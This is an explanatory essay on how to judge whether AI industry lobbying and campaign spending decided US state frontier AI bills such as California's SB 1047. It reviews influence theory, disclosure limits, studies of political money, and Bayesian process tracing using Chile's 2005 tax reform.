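# Attributing AI policy outcomes to industry political money

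## What it means to say that money decided a bill

Since 2024, state legislatures in the United States have passed bills that put safety duties on the developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence models, which the industry calls "frontier" models. Over the same period, AI companies and their investors have put large sums into campaign contributions, paid lobbying, independent spending on elections, and advertising or research meant to affect policy. These are all forms of political money. When a governor vetoes a frontier AI bill or signs a weaker version of it, some people conclude that the industry's money decided the outcome, and others conclude that it changed nothing. Both are claims about cause and effect, and neither follows just because a company spent money and then got what it wanted.

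Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Google opposed the bill and reported $10.7 million in California lobbying for July to September of that year, its largest quarter ever in the state according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). But opponents had also argued against the bill on its merits, and so did Newsom. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. Some well-known AI researchers had spoken against the bill, while others had supported it. A year earlier, Newsom had issued an executive order under which state agencies were already studying AI risks. The lobbying,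 the arguments, part of the expert community and perhaps Newsom's own outlook all favoured a veto, so an observer cannot tell from the veto alone which of them mattered.

Four bills supply most of the cases in which people have argued about this.

| Bill | State | Date | Outcome | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoed it | Developers would have filed safety plans with the attorney general, faced liability for harm, and kept the ability to shut their models down |
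| SB 53 | California | 29 September 2025 | Newsom signed it | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents; whistleblowers gain protection |
| RAISE Act | New York | December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating changes | Large developers take precautions against catastrophic risks and report safety incidents |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2025–26 session | See the section on Illinois | Safety duties for developers of the most capable models |

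The SB 1047 row follows the account in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### Influence, and three things that resemble it

Political scientists who study interest groups use a working definition of influence that Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, takes from Jack Nagel. It defines influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants from a decision and the decision itself. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, define it as control over outcomes, as distinct from control over resources or other actors. By this definition, a company with a hundred lobbyists and no effect on any law has plenty of resources but no influence.

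Lobbying is easy to mistake for influence because it leaves records. Dür notes that groups sometimes lobby hard mainly to impress their own members, and such a campaign may never have had much chance of changing anyone's position. A group can also have influence without lobbying much. The European Commission probably shapes its farm proposals around what farm lobbies would otherwise do to them, so that the lobbies have less to fight. In this process, called anticipated reaction, officials change course because of what a group might do, before it does anything. A group may also have shaped a bill while someone was drafting it, or kept it off the agenda altogether, and then have no reason to lobby later.

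A group may also spend money to cancel an opponent's lobbying, which is called counteractive lobbying. If the two campaigns balance, the bill comes out as it would have with no lobbying. Each side still had influence, since each prevented a result it liked less.

Access means that a group gets to present its demands to a decision-maker. Dür and De Bièvre observe that much European research has studied who gets access rather than the harder question of what it leads to. A governor can meet an executive three times and still do what he had planned before the first meeting.

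A company may also be lucky, getting the veto it wanted for reasons unrelated to anything it did. Dür warns that preferences and outcomes can merely coincide. Where public opinion already backs a group's position, a researcher will easily credit the group with influence that the public had. It is also hard to know what a company really wanted. Companies have reason to exaggerate their demands when bargaining, so an industry that called a bill ruinous and then lost on half its objections may have ended up close to where it hoped to be.

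### Necessary, sufficient, contributing

"Money killed the bill" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the money was necessary, so the governor would have signed the bill if the money had been absent. It can mean that the money was sufficient, so it would have led to the veto even if nothing else had weighed against the bill. Or it can mean that the money contributed, in the sense that some set of the pressures actually present was enough for a veto but would not have been enough without the money. Legal theorists call this third standard the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

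A toy model shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a governor vetoes a bill whenever the total weight against it reaches 3. The weights below are invented.

| Case | Own views | Experts | Money | Money necessary? | Money sufficient? | Money contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1 | No | No | No |

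In case A, the governor would have signed the bill if either the money or his convictions had been missing, so people who blame the money and people who blame his convictions are both right. Case B is overdetermination, where several causes are each enough. The governor would have vetoed the bill without the money, and the money alone would also have produced the veto. In case C, the governor's own views fall one point short of a veto, and either the experts or the money could have supplied that point. Case D is the only one in which the spending did nothing, although the company spent as much as in A and C and the bill was vetoed in all three.

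The practical question is usually the first one. Asking whether a ban on the spending would have saved the bill is asking whether the money was necessary. But money that wasn't necessary may still have played a part, as B and C show, and people who argue about lobbying often assume otherwise.

We don't know how much weight a real governor gives each consideration, so claims that money decided a bill are better stated as probabilities. For example, if a governor would have vetoed a bill with probability 0.70 had the industry spent nothing, and with probability 0.85 given what it did spend, the spending raised the chance of a veto by 15 percentage points. If he then vetoes the bill, and assuming the money never turns a veto into a signature, the probability that the veto depended on the money is (0.85 − 0.70) / 0.85, or about 18%. In this case, the money made a veto noticeably more likely,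 but the governor would probably have vetoed the bill anyway.

A claim that money decided a bill also needs to specify which outcome it means. Money might have been necessary for an amendment that removed one clause but irrelevant to the governor's signature a month later.

### Four rival explanations and their combinations

Each of these decisions has four competing explanations. The spending explanation is that the outcome would have been different without the industry's political money, which is the claim of necessity from the last section. The argument explanation is that arguments persuaded the decision-maker and would have been just as persuasive without the money. The expert explanation is that the decision-maker followed the judgment of respected specialists. The prior-views explanation is that the decision-maker already held beliefs before the campaign that would have led to the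 same decision anyway.

Newsom's veto message fits the last three well and is only weak evidence against the first. A governor who had yielded to pressure would hardly have admitted it, and would also have written about thresholds and evidence.

There are also explanations beyond these four, so ruling out three of them does not establish the fourth. A governor might be thinking of a future election, or of an ally who asked for a favour and offered nothing in return. He might also fear that companies will move away. Dür and De Bièvre use the term structural power for firms' ability to affect policy simply because officials care where they invest. Newsom wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor with that number in mind may worry about losing them without any lobbying. If that concern moved him, the industry influenced his decision, but not through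 its political money.

These explanations also overlap, which causes most of the difficulty. For example, a company pays for an economic study, its lobbyist brings the study to the governor's staff, and the governor reads it and changes his mind. He will say, sincerely, that the evidence persuaded him, but he would have signed the bill without the payment. The argument explanation as defined above is therefore false, because the argument would not have reached him without the money. This is mediation, in which one cause works through another. In a different combination, as in case A, the governor's doubts bring him close to a veto and a campaign leads him to issue it. In a third, money spent two years earlier helped elect an official who already disliked regulation, so the official acts on those views on the day of the vote and nobody needs to lobby.

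Each of these needs to be treated as a separate explanation, with its steps spelled out so that it can be tested. "A bit of everything" can't be tested because it fits whatever an investigator finds. If a paid study changed the governor's mind, its reasoning should appear in the company's material before it appears in his, and he should not have already got it from someone unpaid. If a campaign pushed a doubtful governor over the line, there should be signs that he was doubtful before it began and firmer afterwards. An analyst who treats the four simple explanations as exclusive will also count every sign that the governor believed his own reasons as evidence against the money's influence, which is a mistake where the money paid for those reasons.

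### The forms of political money

Different forms of political money work in different ways. Dür and De Bièvre list direct access to officials, influence over who becomes an official, and appeals to public opinion. They also list structural power, which needs no political spending.

Campaign contributions go to candidates and help fund their re-election, and donors may hope for access or goodwill in return. On 13 September 2024, Google gave $107,500 to 39 sitting legislators and the lieutenant governor, according to a CalMatters story carried by LAist. The legislature had already passed SB 1047 in late August, and the bill was awaiting a decision by Newsom, who was not among the recipients. Those contributions could have affected the votes on the bill only if legislators had expected them.

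Lobbying money pays people to meet officials, give them information and propose amendments. Dür and De Bièvre expect officials to depend more on outside expertise as an issue grows more technical, and testing large AI models is highly technical. So if lobbying influences AI policy, much of that influence will look like officials being persuaded by arguments.

In California, companies also donate to nonprofits at lawmakers' request. A CalMatters analysis found that major AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million on state politics in 2025, counting these gifts, campaign money and lobbying (Piedmont Exedra, *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*, 2026).

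Independent election spending runs mostly through super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The best known in this field is Leading the Future. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others gave it $50 million, and it planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Such spending can change who holds office, and it can also frighten current officeholders. Leading the Future copied the approach of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that, with its affiliates, put $133 million into congressional races in 2024. Doug Calidas of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told the newspaper that politicians in both parties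 were "scared they're going to replicate that model". He works for the opposing side, so this is one interested observer's impression. If he is right, the money can influence officials who never face a hostile advertisement, and no payment will connect it to the bill. The advertisements may not help an investigator either, because the group's strategy was to talk about whatever voters cared about, even if that meant leaving AI out.

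Industry funds advertising and policy research to influence public opinion, or the arguments and expert findings that officials use. Of all the forms of political spending, this is the one whose effects are most likely to be attributed to one of the rival explanations.

A company can use several forms of political spending at once. CalMatters reported that Meta spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, including $20 million for its own political committee and at least $4.6 million for lobbying, so counting only the lobbying would miss most of the money. Companies in the industry also have different policy preferences. The AI developer Anthropic, for example, pledged $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour stricter rules.

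### What disclosure records contain

The lobbying reports required in California and New York do not link payments to bills.

The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Reports by Lobbyist Employers and Persons Spending $5,000 or More* requires a company that employs lobbyists to report every quarter the total it paid to each lobbying firm and the total it paid to its own lobbyists. The company must also list the bills on which it or its lobbying firms communicated directly with officials, but it need not say how much it spent on each bill. For other payments of $2,500 or more to one payee, the company reports the payee's name and a code for the purpose, such as A for advertising or R for research, but the code does not identify a bill.

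In a sample form in the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), a fictional lobbying firm received $9,000 from one client for work on three bills and $10,000 from another for work on two. Both clients' lists include AB268. Because the form doesn't divide the payments by bill, the clients' combined spending on AB268 could be anywhere from almost nothing to $19,000.

The same gap affects the most quoted number about SB 1047, the $10.7 million that Google reported for the quarter of the veto. Google's report listed more than 30 bills, along with the governor's office and several agencies, and gave no breakdown, as LAist noted. CalMatters (2024) found that Google's payments that summer had increased the budgets of two allied groups to hundreds of times their spring level. The groups spent almost all of their money that quarter on advertising firms, and their advertisements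 opposed two bills that would have made technology companies pay towards journalism. Much of Google's record spending that quarter therefore went to fighting the journalism bills. The total shows that Google was lobbying heavily while Newsom was considering SB 1047, but not how much it spent against the bill.

Lobbying totals can be too low or too high. California does not count ordinary trade association dues as lobbying payments, even if the association spends part of them on lobbying. But when a company buys advocacy from an association, both may report the same dollars. CalMatters, in a story on LAist, gave the example of $7 million that Google paid to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and warned that its own statewide totals counted some money more than once.

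New York's statute has the same structure. The New York State Senate's *Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists* (2022) sets out what lobbyists must file, and the Senate's *Semi-annual reports* (2022) does the same for the clients who pay them. Filers list bill numbers in one place and compensation and expenses in another, and the statute does not require them to report an amount per bill or which side they were on. Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026) contrasts New York with Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where lobbyists must state a position. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9557B* (2026), which would change the rule, was in an Assembly committee at the end of May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending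 on bills like the RAISE Act, but the items the statute requires do not show how much was spent on that bill, or whether a given filer opposed the bill outright or only wanted it amended.

Donors are even harder to trace. New York makes a lobbying organisation name anyone who gave more than $2,500 towards its lobbying, but only if the organisation spent over $15,000 on lobbying and at least 3% of its total expenditures went to lobbying in New York. A national group that spends $50 million a year could therefore spend almost $1.5 million on lobbying in Albany without naming any donors. Membership dues are exempt. So are 501(c)(3) charities and those 501(c)(4) advocacy nonprofits whose donors the state's ethics commission thinks might face harassment.

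At the federal level, political money from undisclosed donors usually goes through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained that Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors because it has this legal form. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Such a group may name a candidate and praise or attack his record on AI. If it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", NOTUS reported, it need only tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total. A nonprofit that spends directly on federal elections must still report the advertisements or give to a committee that will report the gift, as Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m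 AI push?* pointed out. Super PACs also disclose what they give to such nonprofits, which is how Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* could find $500,000 that Leading the Future had given to Build American AI, whose other donors remain unknown.

Supporters of regulation also take money from undisclosed donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports, citing one of the group's leaders, that Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First, had more than $50 million in cash in April 2026. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million, so at least $30 million came from donors who have not been publicly named. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the safety side for this lack of disclosure.

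Even committees that have to report may leave gaps. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had routed payments through shell companies to conceal the final recipients (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

Disclosure records can show roughly how much political money a company spent and roughly when. Researchers need other methods to establish whether the money affected a decision, and Dür distinguishes three. Process tracing follows the steps between a group's efforts and the decision in a single case. It tends to understate influence because lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence. The attributed-influence method asks lobbyists, officials or outside experts who had influence, so it measures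 their perceptions. Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each group wanted, and tends to overstate influence because it can't distinguish influence from luck.

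## Experiments and large studies on what political money buys

Anyone judging whether money decided an AI bill starts with some idea of how often money decides bills. Researchers have studied this extensively, mostly among members of the US Congress, and have generally found smaller effects than the public expects. But there is little evidence on threats, very large sums or governors, which are what people most often have in mind when they say that the AI industry bought a veto.

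### Experiments on officials

Donors and lobbyists normally choose whom to approach, and they tend to choose officials who already agree with them. In an experiment, researchers choose at random, so a difference between the officials who were approached and those who weren't is much easier to interpret.

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get better meetings. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy organisation that wanted members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. CREDO emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen third of the offices that these people were campaign donors, and told the rest only that they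 were constituents. The table shows the seniority of the officials each group of offices offered.

| Most senior person offered | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or higher | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or higher | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Legislative assistant, district director or higher | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
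| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the word "donors" made no difference. Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, and chance could easily explain that gap. But they were much more likely to meet someone with power. At the level of chief of staff, the counts were 8 of 64 offices for donors and 3 of 127 for the comparison group. The effect is probably real, but these counts are too small to estimate its size precisely.

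This experiment tested access. The emails didn't claim that anyone had donated to the member in question, and Kalla and Broockman think that a large cheque handed over in person would increase access at least as much. That seems likely, though they didn't test it. They also couldn't tell whether the offices hoped for donations or assumed that donors knew more about the issue. The experiment provides almost no evidence about policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to show an effect either way, and the proportions were equal in the two groups.

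Once lobbyists have access, they mostly provide information. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018 to test whether that information changes legislators' public positions. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators face to face in a southern state. The experiment covered 16 bills and 81 of the 99 members of the lower house, and he briefed each legislator assigned to him on four random bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in his group, compared with 16.3% in the control group.

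The other three experiments took place in a northern legislature and included about 200 legislators each. A private college's lobbyist ran two of them, and the president of a trade association ran the third. They emailed legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. In the first, 1.4% of those who got the research did so, compared with 2.9% of those who didn't. In the second, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%, and in the third, nobody in either group tweeted. After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated effects of −1.2, −1.4, −0.9 and 0 percentage points across the four experiments. None was statistically distinguishable from zero.

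The face-to-face experiment is more informative than the email experiments because its margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 3 points. In the email experiments, so few legislators tweeted that even a gain of 2 points would have been a large proportional increase. In two of them, the control group was also asked to tweet, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding a one-page research sheet.

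In the southern state, a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust information from staff more than from lobbyists, but their figures support this only weakly. By chance, the staffer had drawn two bills that were already popular, and adjusting for this cuts the effect to 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. An earlier experiment by Zelizer with the same staffer, in which briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 points, provides better support. If officials do discount what lobbyists tell them, a company has a reason to pay for arguments that reach officials through someone who looks independent.

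Camp and colleagues also had to exclude some people from their experiments. The college's lobbyist insisted on contacting certain party leaders himself rather than leaving it to chance whether they were contacted, and the trade association experiment excluded leaders and key committee heads. So the experiments provide little evidence about the few people a lobbyist most wants to persuade. They also began after other people had largely settled the text of the bills.

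Christian Grose and his colleagues studied personal contact in the experiment behind *Social Lobbying* (2022). A lobbying firm randomly divided all the members of the California legislature into three groups. It asked one group for a meeting at the office and another for a meeting in a restaurant, and left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide for a social media post supporting a state policy. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, reports that the restaurant group gave its support over 25 percentage points more often than either of the others. Camp and colleagues put the effect in the same experiment at 12 points. One of these figures may count everyone the firm invited and the other only those who came, but neither account explains the difference.

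Either figure is large compared with the results for research sheets. But a social media post is a small step for a legislator, and the dinners were least effective with legislators whose views were far from the client's. One of the researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm, so a replication by people outside the lobbying industry would be useful.

### Why donations and votes go together

Legislators who receive an industry's money tend to vote the way the industry wants. This is true even where the money doesn't affect votes, because donors give to legislators who already agree with them. Suppose donations have no effect in a legislature where 50 members like an industry and vote for its bills 90% of the time, and 50 dislike it and do so 10% of the time. If the industry gives to 40 of the members who like it and 5 of those who don't, recipients will support its bills about 81% of the time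 and everyone else about 25% of the time. A newspaper could then truthfully report that recipients were three times as likely to support the industry's bills.

Researchers can also make the opposite error and underestimate what money buys. Suppose the industry gives nothing to its reliable supporters and donates only to wavering members, raising their chance of voting yes from 40% to 55%. The recipients will still vote yes less often than the reliable supporters, so a researcher could conclude that the money was wasted. Kalla and Broockman point out that this could hide real effects in the older research.

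In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether donations from political action committees (PACs) affected votes in Congress. PACs are the regulated funds through which companies and unions give to candidates. In three out of four instances, the donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support. The researchers then analyzed the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gave House members from 1978 to 1994 for voting with business.

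In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs went with a rise of at most 2 points on the Chamber's 100-point scale, and an extra $50,000 from labour PACs went with a change of 6 points. Replacing a member with one from the other party changed the score by more than 30 points. But the effect of money disappeared when Ansolabehere and colleagues compared each member's score only with the same member's scores in other years.

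This is good evidence that much of the raw correlation comes from donors choosing allies. But comparing a member with himself over time can't detect the influence of steady donations that keep him loyal for ten years, because neither the money nor the votes change. Votes also don't capture all the ways a legislator can help a donor, such as rewriting a clause in committee or letting a bill die there.

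The amounts were also small. PACs could give a candidate at most $10,000 per two-year election cycle, and the average gift in 2000 was $1,700. In that cycle, all PACs together put about $20 million into independent spending, roughly a sixth of what Leading the Future alone was prepared to spend on the 2026 elections. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, but adjusting them wouldn't close the gap.

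The economist Gordon Tullock asked in 1972 why companies don't give far more if donations buy policy. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in the 2000 elections, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts that year. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that donations usually buy little policy, and that most donors give for the same sort of reasons that people give to charity.

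Ansolabehere and colleagues also report an estimate that contributions did change the outcome of a vote. In 1985 the House voted 267 to 146 to keep a sugar subsidy, after the sugar industry had given $192,000. Thomas Stratmann, an economist, calculated that the subsidy would have lost 203 to 210 without the contributions. The subsidy later cost consumers more than $1 billion a year. The researchers doubt that such returns are common, because other companies would have rushed to earn them too. But they accept that money might buy policy in some niches, and a frontier AI bill could be such a case.

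### Who wins across many issues

Votes are a narrow measure, so other researchers have followed whole issues to see who got what they wanted. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied 98 issues on which groups had lobbied the federal government. They picked the issues at random, whereas people who study lobbying usually pick famous fights. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina research magazine, the team interviewed more than 300 people, read 20,000 lobbying reports and followed each issue for four years.

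Sixty percent of the lobbying campaigns studied in *Lobbying and Policy Change* failed to change policy. According to the publisher's summary, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, and the system strongly favoured the status quo. A bill's supporters have to get it through committees, two chambers and a president or governor, while its opponents can stop it at any one of those stages. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that defenders of the status quo also lobby far less than their challengers. A company that opposes new rules therefore often wins without much effort.

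The 5% figure describes how well a side's resources predict whether it wins. If counteractive lobbying usually left the two sides evenly matched, resources would predict badly even if they influenced policy. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues similarly that a small set of entrenched groups does affect which policies pass, while the total resources on each side cancel out. A review from the Cato Institute notes that the figure also misses the role of money in getting a group into the contest. The concerns of the poor rarely reached the agenda, so they could hardly appear among the 98 issues.

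Egerod and Junk (2022), in *Competitive Lobbying in the Influence Production Process*, tested whether opposing camps hold each other back on 50 policy issues in five European countries. They found that the traits that made one camp more successful also reduced the success of the other. Their work builds on a theory from the economist Gary Becker, which predicts that extra lobbying by one side hardly changes the balance of influence if the other side can match it, but gives the first side an advantage if the other has run out of money or learns of the campaign too late. For a claim about an AI bill, the ratio of the two sides' spending therefore matters less than whether the weaker side could still respond.

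Business often loses in the European Union. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, collected the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups on 112 disputed issues within 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. They counted a group as gaining if the final law brought policy closer to the group's ideal than no law would have. Citizen groups did better than business on this measure. The researchers argue that this is because the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, wants a steady output of regulation and gets most of its proposals passed. Companies that would prefer no new rule can therefore at best limit their losses once a proposal appears.

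Dür and colleagues say that they measured success, not influence. Their baseline is no rule, so a company that turned a very costly rule into a moderately costly one would still count as a loser. They also looked only at proposals the Commission had already made, so they would miss anything that business kept off the agenda. Two earlier studies found no difference between types of group, which is another reason not to treat the ranking as settled.

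The other result, which is more useful for AI bills, is that business did better where few groups were fighting over a proposal and where the European Parliament had a smaller role. Both conditions keep a decision among a small number of officials and lobbyists. Once an issue becomes controversial, more groups join in, and politicians have to worry about people other than the regulated companies.

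In *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2013), de Figueiredo and Richter list many papers reporting that lobbying affects tariffs, financial regulation and government budgets. They warn readers to treat these papers critically, because firms don't lobby at random, just as they don't donate at random. Still, many of these decisions give a specific benefit to a few firms, as does a definition or an exemption inside a larger bill.

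### Lobbying as help for people who already agree

Lobbyists spend a lot of their time on legislators who already agree with them, rather than on the undecided, which suggests that lobbying is not mainly persuasion. De Figueiredo and Richter report a growing consensus that groups lobby allies and legislators near the middle, and leave committed opponents alone. One explanation, from David Austen-Smith and John Wright, is that groups lobby their allies to counteract lobbying by the other side. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) offers another explanation, that lobbyists help legislators do what they already want to do.

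A legislator cares about more issues than her staff can handle. A lobbyist who shares her aim on one of them can supply research, a draft amendment and a plan for winning over colleagues. The legislator then does more on that issue than she could alone, and may lobby other legislators herself. Her beliefs and her vote haven't changed, so a study of roll-call votes would find no effect from the lobbying.

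A state senator might already think that a frontier AI bill would burden small developers, but have nobody on her staff who can write a workable exemption. If a lawyer paid by the industry writes one and she introduces it because she agrees with it, she can honestly say that nobody changed her mind. Yet without the industry's money, there might have been no exemption, or one so badly written that her colleagues rejected it. Her prior views then explain her vote, but the industry's spending may explain the exemption. Groups that favour regulation can give the same help to a bill's sponsor.

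An investigator therefore has to ask who turned an official's view into a clause, and whether the official's own staff could have done so.

Recent work also supports the idea that lobbyists seek out like-minded legislators. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) studies lobbying of Congress on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade, and reports that conservative groups are more likely to lobby legislators from more conservative districts. According to its statistical model of votes, lobbying has a modest effect and moves legislators slightly towards the opinion of their own districts. The paper uses campaign contributions to stand in for lobbying contacts, because US disclosure forms don't name the legislators whom lobbyists meet, so it can't separate the effect of donations from the effect of lobbying.

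### What to expect of an AI bill

Before looking at any particular AI bill, it is reasonable to expect that political money got the industry better meetings, quite possibly changed some of the text, and less often reversed the final decision. These expectations are not equally well supported. The one about meetings rests on a randomised experiment, while the one about text rests on Hall and Deardorff's theory, studies of narrow benefits, and the fact that the experiments with null results began after the text was mostly fixed. Strong evidence from a single case should be able to overturn these expectations.

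A frontier AI bill is technical and little known in its first months. Industry should have the most influence then, since legislators need outside expertise and few rival groups are there to offer it. If the bill becomes well known, opponents of the industry join in, journalists pay attention, and the advantage should shrink. The finding that business often loses in Brussels applies less well to American state bills, which usually start with one legislator rather than a commission that gets most of its proposals passed, and which a governor can veto.

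The advantage of the status quo also depends on how far a bill has advanced. Dying in committee is the most common outcome for a bill, so it is weak evidence of anyone's influence. But a bill on a governor's desk has already passed most of the points where bills die, so the 60% failure rate in Washington is a poor guide to whether the governor will sign it.

A campaign aimed at one governor might also have a much larger effect than the average campaign. If 95 out of 100 campaigns had no effect and the other five each raised the chance of success by 60 percentage points, the average effect would be 3 points. A study of 98 issues could easily miss an effect that small, even though the money would usually have decided the outcome in those five cases.

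A governor is also a very different target from the people in these studies. Each House member has one of 435 votes, so changing one member's vote rarely changes a law, and donors divide their money among hundreds of members. A governor can usually stop a bill with a veto, so the industry can direct its whole effort at one person. The experiments didn't test such an effort. They used emails, briefings and dinners, and those in the northern state left out some of the most powerful legislators.

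Leaving the decision to one person also has disadvantages for the industry. Everyone else with a stake in the bill knows whom to persuade, so the governor hears from researchers, unions, party allies and the press, and donors have to compete with all of them. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that donors have little influence over politicians who can raise enough money elsewhere, which may describe a well-known governor better than a new member of a state assembly.

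Studies that compare payments with decisions also miss any threat that worked without being carried out. Kalla and Broockman say that researchers who count only the money spent are like police who decide that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

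## Chile's 2005 tax reform as a model of process tracing

Large studies show what to expect of political money in general, but explaining a particular vote requires evidence from the decision process itself, such as who proposed what, who resisted, and how the participants explained themselves afterwards. Process tracing uses such evidence to choose between explanations. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how likely it would be under each explanation.

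*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), by the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman, applies the method to Chile's 2005 tax reform and puts a number on every judgement. Few analyses of a political decision are this explicit, so a reader who disagrees can find the exact step to dispute. Fairfield had conducted 216 interviews during her research in Chile. Business lost in this case, although its allies in the Senate had protected it for years.

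### Why the right voted for the reform

Article 57 bis of Chile's tax law gave a tax benefit to owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The governing centre-left coalition discussed abolishing the benefit in 1990, 1995, 1998 and 2001, but gave up each time because the right-wing coalition, which had a Senate majority, opposed abolition. The 1998 reform did close the benefit to new claimants, but existing claimants kept it.

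During the 2005 presidential campaign, Chile's Catholic bishops denounced the country's extreme inequality. The right's candidate, Lavín, blamed the government for it. President Lagos answered by calling Article 57 bis a tremendous source of inequality and asking, "why don't we agree to eliminate 57 bis in less than 24 hours?" The right accepted the challenge and voted to abolish the article, reversing its earlier position and going against the wishes of its core supporters, business owners and high earners.

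Fairfield's explanation is that Lagos's appeal to fairness worked because it came during a close race in which inequality had become a major issue. The right feared that a vote against abolition would cost Lavín the election. Fairfield and Charman call this the equity-appeal explanation, and they compare it with three rivals, under each of which the right would have accepted the reform anyway:

- The institutional explanation is that Chile's stable parties and rules encourage cooperation, since parties know they will have to bargain with each other again.
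- The median-voter explanation is that parties competing for votes adopt whatever policy benefits the voter in the middle, who owned none of these shares.
- The core-constituency explanation is that the right's wealthy supporters no longer cared much about the benefit, because they had been selling the eligible shares since 1998.

### The four classic tests

Many process tracers sort evidence using four tests that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera set out in a 1997 guide to research methods. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

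An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. If Lagos's challenge changed the right's position, the right can't have promised to vote for abolition a month earlier. A document containing such a promise would rule out the equity-appeal explanation. Without one, that explanation remains possible, but so do several others.

A smoking-gun test is the reverse. If a right-wing deputy admits that his party voted for the reform only to protect its candidate, that strongly supports the equity-appeal explanation. If no deputy admits it, the explanation is only slightly weaker, because politicians seldom admit such things even when they are true.

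A straw-in-the-wind test slightly raises or lowers confidence in an explanation. Heavy newspaper coverage of Lagos's challenge would be a little more likely if the challenge mattered, but journalists might have covered it heavily anyway. A doubly decisive test either confirms the explanation or rules it out. A complete recording of the meeting where the right decided how to vote might do this, but researchers rarely get one.

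The table gives an invented example of each. The last two columns show how much the result should change an analyst's confidence in the explanation relative to one rival.

| Test | Chance of passing if the explanation is true | Chance of passing if the rival is true | Passing favours the explanation by | Failing favours the rival by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
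| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 2% | 49 to 1 | 49 to 1 |

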